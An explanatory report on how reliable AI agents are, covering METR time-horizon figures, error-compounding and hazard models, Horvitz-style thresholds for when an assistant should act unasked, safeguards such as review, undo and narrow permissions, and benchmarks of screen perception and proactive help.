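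The half-life model makes a prediction that METR's figures can test, namely that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min | about 0.10 |

The first pair comes from Ord, and the next two come from METR, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 80% figure for that model is less firmly sourced. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

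All of these ratios are below the prediction. With a 12-hour half-life, Opus 4.6 should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of nearly four hours, but its 80% horizon was 70 minutes. Its exact ratio is very uncertain because the 95% interval for its 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 80% horizon is held at 70 minutes, that interval gives ratios from 0.22 down to 0.02.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

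In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the predicted ratio becomes 0.322^(1/0.6), or 0.15, which is much closer to the values in the table. Perhaps an agent that has got through the start of a task has already understood it, and the rest is easier.

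However, the same ratio can arise even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. In a hypothetical suite, every task has a constant hazard, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Overall success falls to 80% at about 44 minutes, because agents have already failed some of the hard tasks. It doesn't reach 50% until 4.9 hours, because agents rarely fail the easy ones, so the ratio is again 0.15. METR's results show a mixture of this sort. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

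Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If METR's logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks produces exactly that curve, and so does some mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises as the task goes on. The low ratio is therefore evidence against all tasks having the same half-life, but it cannot show that the hazard falls within a task.

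The curve may not reflect a sequence of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's Elo rating, and an attempt as a match between agent and task. This model fits the data about as well as the half-life model does. Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Within that range, a small shortfall in ability could therefore make an 80% horizon much shorter. That might help explain the figures for o3 and GPT-5, but it is less helpful for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is above 30 minutes.

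Zhao tried to separate these explanations by looking at how often repeated runs of the same task agree. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data, and saw signs of a rising one for some of the leading models. This inference holds only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be in a short task.

Zhao tested that requirement on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model received a starting number and two lists, and had to work through the lists by multiplying and adding, reporting every result. Each 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a 24-step problem. The model got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long runs. By the compounding formula, its average error rate per step rose from about 0.6% to 1.4% on identical steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap between 48-step and 96-step problems.

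For Qwen3-8B, most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Two small models doing artificial arithmetic are very different from an agent comparing contracts, but the result casts doubt on estimating the error rate on a long job by compounding the rate measured on short ones. When Zhao supplied the correct 24th value and set the second half as a separate problem, the error rate fell back to roughly that of the short version. This suggests that engineers could reduce errors by dividing an agent's work in the same way, provided each intermediate result can be checked.

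### Where the measurements run out

METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026 but soon had too few again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Tasks that an agent completes about half the time are the most useful for estimating its 50% horizon, and few of these remained for the newest models. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

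Human timings add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these timings could plausibly raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. In January, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

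METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, a model from February, is therefore out of date as a measure of the best software agents, but a higher figure wouldn't necessarily apply to a job such as deciding whether a user would mind a slower connection.

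Very long horizons may also be hard to define. Cotra suspects that a project lasting months usually consists of shorter tasks that a team could divide up. METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour problems in its own suite as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

### From 80% to 99%

By that rule, much of a persistent agent's work consists of short tasks. Checking a bill every month for ten years is 120 small tasks, and the user needs nearly all of them to go right. An agent that handles one errand a day at 80% reliability fails about 73 times a year, compared with about four times at 99%. The 99% horizon would be more useful to such a user, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

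Extrapolations from the 50% and 80% horizons differ widely depending on the curve used. Every curve in the table has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves also pass through 80% at 70 minutes, which the constant-hazard curve cannot do.

| Assumed curve | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | about 10 minutes |
| Logistic, as METR uses | about 19 seconds |
| Weibull | about 7 seconds |

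All three figures are estimates, not measurements. The constant hazard gives the most optimistic answer but fits the 80% figure worst. The other two models agree at both known points, yet their answers still differ by a factor of more than two. When researchers fit them to all the data, the gap can be much larger. Ord cites a Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon that is one twentieth of the logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, though the logistic fits slightly better, and he concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

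METR is more optimistic about the trend. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. Even if that is right, we can't work out the current 99% horizon from the growth rate alone. At a doubling every 131 days, going from seven seconds to ten minutes would take more than two years, so the choice of curve matters a good deal to anyone deciding when to trust an agent with a job.

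### Errors that cluster and errors that cost more

An accurate error rate per step isn't enough to predict how many jobs will succeed, because real errors are correlated. Suppose an agent makes an average of one error per 100-step job. If the errors are independent, 37% of jobs have no errors. But if errors come in bursts of ten, for example because misreading a contract causes errors in the nine steps that depend on it, about 90% of jobs have none. The jobs that do have errors are then much worse, and a user who has seen several error-free jobs in a row may have stopped checking.

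Retrying helps less when attempts are correlated. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on a third of tasks and never on another third, as in METR's results for GPT-5, and that each attempt at the rest has an even chance. Its average is still 50%, but at least one of three attempts succeeds on only 62.5% of tasks. Retrying also requires someone to recognise which attempt succeeded.

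The formulas, like METR's scores, treat all failures the same. One agent might fail at 10% of its jobs by reporting that it found no better internet plan, while another might fail at only 2% by ordering a new line twice. Many people would prefer the first agent despite its lower success rate.

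## When an assistant should act unasked, and how often it must be right

Some errors are far worse than others, so anyone deciding whether an agent should act unasked has to consider how good or bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Eric Horvitz worked out how to do this for a much simpler assistant in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It based the estimate on about 1,000 sample messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

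### Silence, a question or an action

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question, given the evidence, and let u be the value of an outcome to the user. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Only the differences matter. Let B be how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user wants the action, and C how much worse it is when the user doesn't. Acting is the better choice when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, which happens when p is above the threshold

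p* = C / (B + C)

Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. A question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but it is worth less than doing what the user wanted without asking. In the invented example below, doing nothing scores zero.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 | 10p − 2 |
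| Act | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 |

Below 20%, doing nothing has the highest expected value. Between 20% and 80% the assistant should ask, and above 80% it should act. If it couldn't ask, it should act above 50% and do nothing below that.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Sometimes asking isn't worthwhile. Suppose the user is in a meeting, so the penalty for asking a question rises by four points but the penalty for silently adding a calendar entry stays the same. Asking is now worth 10p − 6, which is never the highest of the three options, so the assistant should do nothing when p is below 50% and act when it is above.

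*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to agents that watch a user's affairs continuously. If such an agent does nothing now, it can still learn more and act later. For example, if next month's internet bill will show whether an $18 increase was a one-off repair charge, waiting a month does little harm and could spare the user a pointless message. The paper also shows that a question has no informational value if none of the possible answers would change what the agent does next.

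The rule is only as good as its probabilities. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, separately estimated the probability that a user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it. Their threshold for acceptance is

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing a real need. If the two costs are equal, an agent that is certain of the need should speak up when acceptance is at least 50% likely. If the need is only 25% likely, acceptance has to be 80% likely.

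On recorded streams of coding, writing and everyday activity, more than half of the offers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were false alarms. Both are old models, and they were guided only by a prompt. A small model that Fu and colleagues trained for the purpose reduced the figure to 23%. But when they tested the thresholds on their own with uncalibrated probabilities, a plain 50% cut-off beat both versions that weighed how bad each kind of error would be. A formula that magnifies differences in p also magnifies errors in p, and one of those versions caught only 39% of the occasions for help, compared with 92% for the plain cut-off.

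### From a threshold to a success rate

Horvitz's p is the probability that the user wants something done. An agent that books flights or changes contracts can also guess correctly what the user wants and then do it wrong. If the user wants 95% of the agent's actions and the agent carries out 95% of those correctly, about 90% of its actions turn out well. From here on, p is this combined success rate.

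Let v be the value of a success and L the loss from an error, with doing nothing worth zero. Unattended action is worthwhile on average when p × v exceeds (1 − p) × L, or

p > L / (L + v)

An agent should act unasked only if its chance of success is above L/(v + L), which is Horvitz's threshold with v as the benefit of a success and L as the harm of a failure. If an agent saves its user $3 each time it succeeds and costs $300 each time it fails, it has to succeed more than 300/303 of the time, or about 99%. At 95%, it would lose an average of $12.15 per action.

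Now suppose the user reviews every action before it takes effect. Each review costs $1 of the user's time and catches 90% of errors, and a caught error is worth nothing either way. If c is the cost of a review and m is the share of errors it misses, the condition becomes

p > (c + mL) / (v + mL)

With these figures, the required success rate is (1 + 30) / (3 + 30), or about 94%. Review is better until the agent succeeds about 99.6% of the time, because above that the errors it prevents are worth less than the dollar it costs. These thresholds give three ranges that match Horvitz's. The agent should leave the job alone below 94%, ask for approval between 94% and 99.6%, and go ahead above 99.6%.

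The assumption that review catches 90% of errors is similar to one used in industry. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed control system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure might be one in a hundred. An agent with a 67% success rate would be worth having if the user caught 99% of its errors, but the required rate would go back up to 98.7% if the user caught only half. Someone approving requests on a phone has had no such training, and usage records would be needed to show how people actually review agents.

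The size of a possible error matters most in these formulas. The table keeps the $3 benefit and the $1 review.

| Cost of an error | Success rate needed unattended | Success rate needed with review |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 35% |
| $30 | 91% | 67% |
| $300 | 99.0% | 94% |
| $3,000 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| $30,000 | 99.99% | 99.93% |

When an error costs only a dollar, reviewing every action wastes time. When errors are expensive, each tenfold increase in their cost adds roughly another nine to the required success rate, for example raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

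This is why irreversible actions need a much more reliable agent. If the user can cancel a mistaken order and lose only $10, the agent needs to succeed just 77% of the time. If the user can't cancel and loses $300, it needs to succeed 99% of the time. Many actions fall in between because the user can cancel only after noticing the mistake. If the user notices nine out of ten bad orders in time, the average loss is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $300 = $39, and the agent needs to succeed 93% of the time.

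Telling an agent to act only when it is 99% sure doesn't make it right 99% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a similar instruction for tests of language models. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and that it will lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right one. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow such instructions. The model became more careful when they raised the target from 10% to 90%. It declined to answer 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, which was still well below the 90% target.

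### Living with 99%

Even with a 99% success rate, an agent that takes 50 actions a day makes an error every two days on average. At 99.9% it makes one every 20 days, and at 99.99% one every 200 days. An agent that just meets the 94% requirement with review makes three errors a day. The user has to check 50 requests a day to find them and still misses one every three or four days. By this calculation the user breaks even, but few people would keep such an agent.

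Engineers in other fields set limits on failure according to the harm it can do. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator on the systems of large aircraft, gives these approximate limits:

| Severity | Example of the effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
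| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Industrial safety systems have a similar scale. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists four safety integrity levels for equipment that has to work at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The lowest level allows up to one dangerous failure in every 10 times the equipment is needed, and the highest allows up to one in 10,000. For systems in continuous use, Britain's Health and Safety Executive accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

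These figures count failures per hour or per demand, so they don't translate directly into a success rate per action. An agent that takes 50 actions a day averages roughly two an hour around the clock. At 99.9% reliability, it would make about two errors per 1,000 hours, which is near the FAA's limit for minor failures. To stay within the limit for major failures, it could make only one error in about 200,000 actions. An assistant that sorts newsletters doesn't need to be that reliable, but one that can move a user's savings could do harm that most people would call major, even if nobody is injured.

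In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think agents working unattended where the stakes are high need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Below that, they argue, it matters a lot whether an agent fails predictably and in ways people can fix. They accept lower reliability from tools whose output somebody reviews. Their range is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it is in line with the formula when an error does a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much harm as a success does good.

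### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called the effort behind such figures a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. He had a nearly perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but in 2025 he still considered self-driving cars far from finished.

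If Karpathy is right, each tenfold cut in errors takes the same amount of work but brings a smaller benefit. For the agent with 50 actions a day and $300 errors, going from 90% to 99% saves the user $1,350 a day in losses. Going to 99.9% saves another $135, and going to 99.99% saves another $13.50. A company with millions of users may still find that worthwhile. It has less reason to continue if the errors are cheap, so a product's success rate may level off well below what a user with more at stake would need.

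Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Using them in a new field might therefore be more like bringing a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he still saw many gaps in what the models could do. Rabanser and colleagues also expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

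Nobody in this exchange offers measurements of how much effort each added nine of reliability takes for language-model agents. The idea is plausible because common failures are easy to find and rare ones are not. An engineer testing an agent at 99.9% has to watch about 1,000 actions to see one error, and that error may have nothing in common with the next. But the five years at Tesla are weak evidence of how long a nine takes elsewhere. Karpathy limits the argument to work where failure has serious consequences. He includes professional software, where he considers the possible harm "almost unbounded", and leaves out programming for fun.

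### Getting by with fewer nines

Under the break-even formula, raising p or lowering L can make an agent worthwhile. Cursor, a code editor, keeps L low in its Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key or ignore by typing on. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Tab with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The break-even point is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), so Tab should make a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion that will probably be rejected can still be worth showing because the programmer can check it at a glance. The real reward is more complicated than this. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28%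 higher rate.

An agent can often limit the harm of a wrong guess by doing less of the task. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that, in general, agents do a smaller part of the job when unsure, and get that part right. An agent might draft an email without sending it, or fill a shopping basket and leave the payment to the user.

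Undo is the most obvious safeguard, but it is harder to provide for an agent than for a word processor. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which the harness can always roll back by deleting text, from the agent's effects on the world, which the harness can only partly roll back. Deleting the record of a sent email from the context doesn't retrieve the email. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that prepare to reverse an agent's actions. SagaLLM works out a compensating action for each step in advance, such as a cancellation for a booking, and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each group of changes and has a separate agent to undo them.

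Whether an action is reversible may depend on circumstances that the tool's description leaves out. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes of reversibility and tested recovery with files, databases and web browsers. Recovery depended on whether the earlier state had been saved and on what had changed since. They then replayed recorded agent runs with a guard that used these classes to determine when to stop for approval. The guard stopped the relevant action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could trace it to an action. A rule that distinguished only between reading and writing stopped it in 18 of those runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added nine requests for approval.

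That is a small drawback compared with the protection, though the classes are still uncertain. A reviewer working with AI assistance agreed with the register on only 75 of 148 tools.

Narrow permissions limit L even if nobody notices the error. If an agent can spend at most $20 and can do no other damage, acting unasked for a $3 benefit is worthwhile when the agent is at least 87% likely to be right. The limit has to apply to total spending, because a limit of $20 per purchase does little to stop an agent that buys the same thing 50 times. The harness or the bank also has to enforce it, so that a mistaken model can't change it. The FAA similarly tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure can't be catastrophic. By that standard, a design in which one wrong model output could empty a bank account is unacceptable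 even if the model is almost never wrong.

Under Tang and colleagues' decision rule, an agent may not act without the user's permission, no matter how large the expected benefit. It must also rule out any permitted action with more than a small, fixed probability of severe loss. It then compares the remaining actions by their expected benefit.

All these safeguards make the agent less useful. An agent that can only draft and suggest saves less time than one that finishes the job, so v falls along with L. This seems a good trade for the internet bill, because the user has to step in only for the contract.

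### What an error really costs

A user can estimate v fairly well, since the saving on a bill or the time an errand takes is easy to see. L is much harder to estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect its real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A wrong date in a calendar might waste ten minutes or make the user miss a job interview. Some losses, such as those from a private message sent to the wrong person, have no agreed value, and the harm may fall on someone other than the user.

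The worst errors are rare, so a user's experience is a poor guide to the average cost of an error. Suppose 99% of an agent's errors cost $10 and 1% cost $10,000. The average error costs about $110, so if each success is worth $3, the agent has to succeed 97.3% of the time to break even. After 50 errors, there is still a 61% chance that the user has never had an expensive one. This user would reasonably estimate the average cost at $10 and conclude that a 77% success rate was enough. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the user would seem to be gaining an average of $1.70 per action while losing about $8.30.

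*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures safety by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the consequences. It reports the result separately from its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still get a good average. Even a correct average can mislead a person with little money. A company that runs a million agents can absorb a $10,000 error, but someone with $5,000 in the bank can't make up for it with thousands of later $3 savings.

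## Experiments on perceiving a user's situation and inferring what they want

Before an agent can decide whether to act unasked, it has to estimate what its user wants, using only what the harness puts into the context window. For the internet bill, that input could be a PDF attachment, a page on the provider's website or a notification showing the first few words of an email. If the model misreads $78 as $73, or never receives the email explaining the higher price, careful reasoning later won't help.

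### What reaches the model

Screenshots are the most general input, because software can capture almost anything a person can see on a screen. Many applications also provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text on the screen, designed mainly for the screen readers that blind people use. The tree contains the exact text, so the model doesn't have to read it from an image. However, some trees are incomplete, and a chart may appear as a single unlabelled item. Notifications are short texts about something that has just changed. The model receives sound as a transcript or as audio tokens, and video usually as a series of still images.

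To convert an image into tokens, software divides it into small squares, and a neural network turns these into lists of numbers that the model can process alongside text. If each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, an ordinary screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 2,040 tokens. Halving the width and height cuts this to 510, but characters 12 pixels high shrink to six, and an 8 becomes hard to tell from a 3.

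At one screenshot a second, an eight-hour day would produce 28,800 images, or about 59 million tokens. A million-token context window would fill in just over eight minutes. An agent that watches continuously therefore has to skip most images and summarise the rest.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that uses screenshots to follow what a user is doing and infer what they want. Coco keeps the first and last screenshots from each short period, plus any in between whose pixels differ enough, on average, from the last one kept. A model then writes a note of what the user has been doing, guesses their immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. In later rounds, the model receives recent notes instead of the old screenshots.

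This saves a lot of computation while someone is typing, but an average over the whole screen can hide a small, important change. One digit in a price might cover 240 of the screen's two million pixels. If the price changes and then disappears between the first and last screenshots, the agent may have no record of the change.

### Working on a real screen

By August 2026, agents had nearly solved OSWorld, a test in which they carry out tasks on a real desktop. The typical task takes a person only about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, gives a top score of 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run without an accessibility tree. Several developers have reported scores above the human level, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast such agents work.

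Agents do much worse on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the rules in a tutorial, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's personal details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it has to do. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on the older test, completed 20.6% of these tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint reached, was 54.8%.

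Newer models have improved on this, according to a leaderboard kept by Steel. Every row below except the first comes from runs on these models.

| Model | Partial score | Tasks fully completed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | the benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
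| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | no figure listed | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The runs used different versions of the test, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the two columns of scores matters more to a user, because an expense claim that is three-quarters right may be useless to them.

Agents now have more trouble keeping track of what a task requires than finding the right button. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents usually carried out individual actions well but lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They did worst when a task depended on something the instructions left out, such as the employee number in an old report. Precise visual work was also still hard. On tasks that depended on exact shapes or layouts, GPT-5.5 had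 a partial score of 51.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 43.9%. Both models are older than most of those in the table.

Moving images cause a separate problem because agents in this test work from screenshots. An agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do, acts and waits three seconds, and a pop-up window can move between the screenshot and the click. Faster agents should have less trouble, because less can change before they act. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of realistic delays, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only six of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well agents follow live video.

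An agent may notice something important but not take it into account. In one run, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk.

### Questions that are easy for people

Long tasks combine so many abilities that it is hard to tell how often a model misreads a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with 544 questions that people find easy, about 58% of which include an image. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

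The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change details but require the same ability. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question, without tools. They used these runs to estimate the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 86% on the stricter whole-family measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots, scored 96.8% on single attempts and 83.4% on whole families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%, respectively.

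GPT-6.2 Astra's errors clustered on a few questions, so it gave 16 correct answers much more often than if its errors had been random. With random errors, its single-attempt score of 97.8% would have produced 16 correct answers only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The clustering also meant that asking again hardly helped, since at least one of four attempts was correct on only 97.9% of questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

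Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model that was itself being tested assigned these causes, but a second model from another company attributed a similar share, 72%, to visual perception.

Thinking for longer helped much less with images than with text. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If the model has misread the picture, further reasoning mostly builds on the mistake. An exact text version from the email or the accessibility tree may therefore help an agent read a bill more than extra thinking time would.

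These error rates probably overstate how often a model would misread an ordinary screen, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on single attempts. People did worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, but did well at counting objects, where models were weak. A user may therefore not think to check the things the agent gets wrong.

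*HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the finding about vision. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of visual perception, from reading text to tracking movement. Models were consistently weak at tasks that people do easily.

### Missed chances and unwanted interruptions

An agent may read the screen correctly and still misjudge whether its user wants help. It can stay silent when the user would have welcomed an offer, or interrupt when the user wanted to be left alone. Researchers measure the first error with recall, the share of occasions for help that the agent catches. They measure the second with precision, the share of its offers that the user wanted. The F1 score combines the two:

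F1 = 2 × wanted offers / (2 × wanted offers + unwanted offers + missed chances)

F1 weights missed chances to help and unwanted offers equally. By Horvitz's reasoning, the right balance depends on the user's situation, so an agent with a higher F1 score may not be better for someone who hates interruptions.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 500 hours of recordings of real computer use, mostly by students, with a screenshot every second. About a quarter of the 28,528 recorded events involve a language model, and the researchers treated turning to one as a sign that someone wanted help. In the main tests, a model receives the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether the user needs help now and, if so, what kind. For comparison, the researchers chose similar-looking moments when the user did not ask for help.

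Among models with a plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy, at 64.4%. It caught 81% of the occasions for help, and 61% of its offers came at the right time. GPT-4o-mini caught 96%, but its scores imply that it offered help at about 90% of the test moments, and that about half of all test moments were occasions for help. An agent that always offered help would therefore have had an F1 score of about 67%, and the plain-prompt models scored between 66% and 70%.

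Users probably want help less often in real use than in the test. If they wanted it at one moment in 20, fewer than one in ten of DeepSeek's offers would be welcome at the same error rates. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose comparison moments that were hard to tell apart from real requests. The models had even more trouble working out what the user wanted, and none of those using only a prompt identified the right category of request more than 39% of the time.

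These models are now old. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 741 examples of real behaviour from the recordings raised its accuracy at timing from 57.3% to 74.0%, while training it on the same number of artificial examples raised it to only 62.1%.

Recordings can't show how a user would respond to an assistant's offer, so *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates both the user and the assistant. A language model plays the user and has to move through a phone's apps screen by screen, as a person would. The assistant can reach all the apps directly and receives the full text of notifications, while the simulated user receives only a shortened version. In one example, a roommate texts that the soap has run out while the user has a half-finished shopping list, and a good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

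The assistant has two parts. The first observes with read-only tools and can either wait or make a proposal. If the user accepts the proposal, the second part, which has full access, carries it out. A wrong guess about what the user wants therefore leads only to an unwanted message, unless the user approves the proposal by mistake.

On 143 scenarios, the best models succeeded about 42% of the time.

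| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude and Gemini Flash did equally well on the tasks, but Claude interrupted less often. Qwen's proposals were often acceptable, but it completed few scenarios, so its main weakness was carrying out the work. Gemma's problem was timing. After 75% of its proposals, the simulated user neither accepted nor refused but looked for more information, for example by opening the email that the proposal was about. The user might have welcomed the same offer a minute later. Counting only accepted and rejected offers would not reveal this problem.

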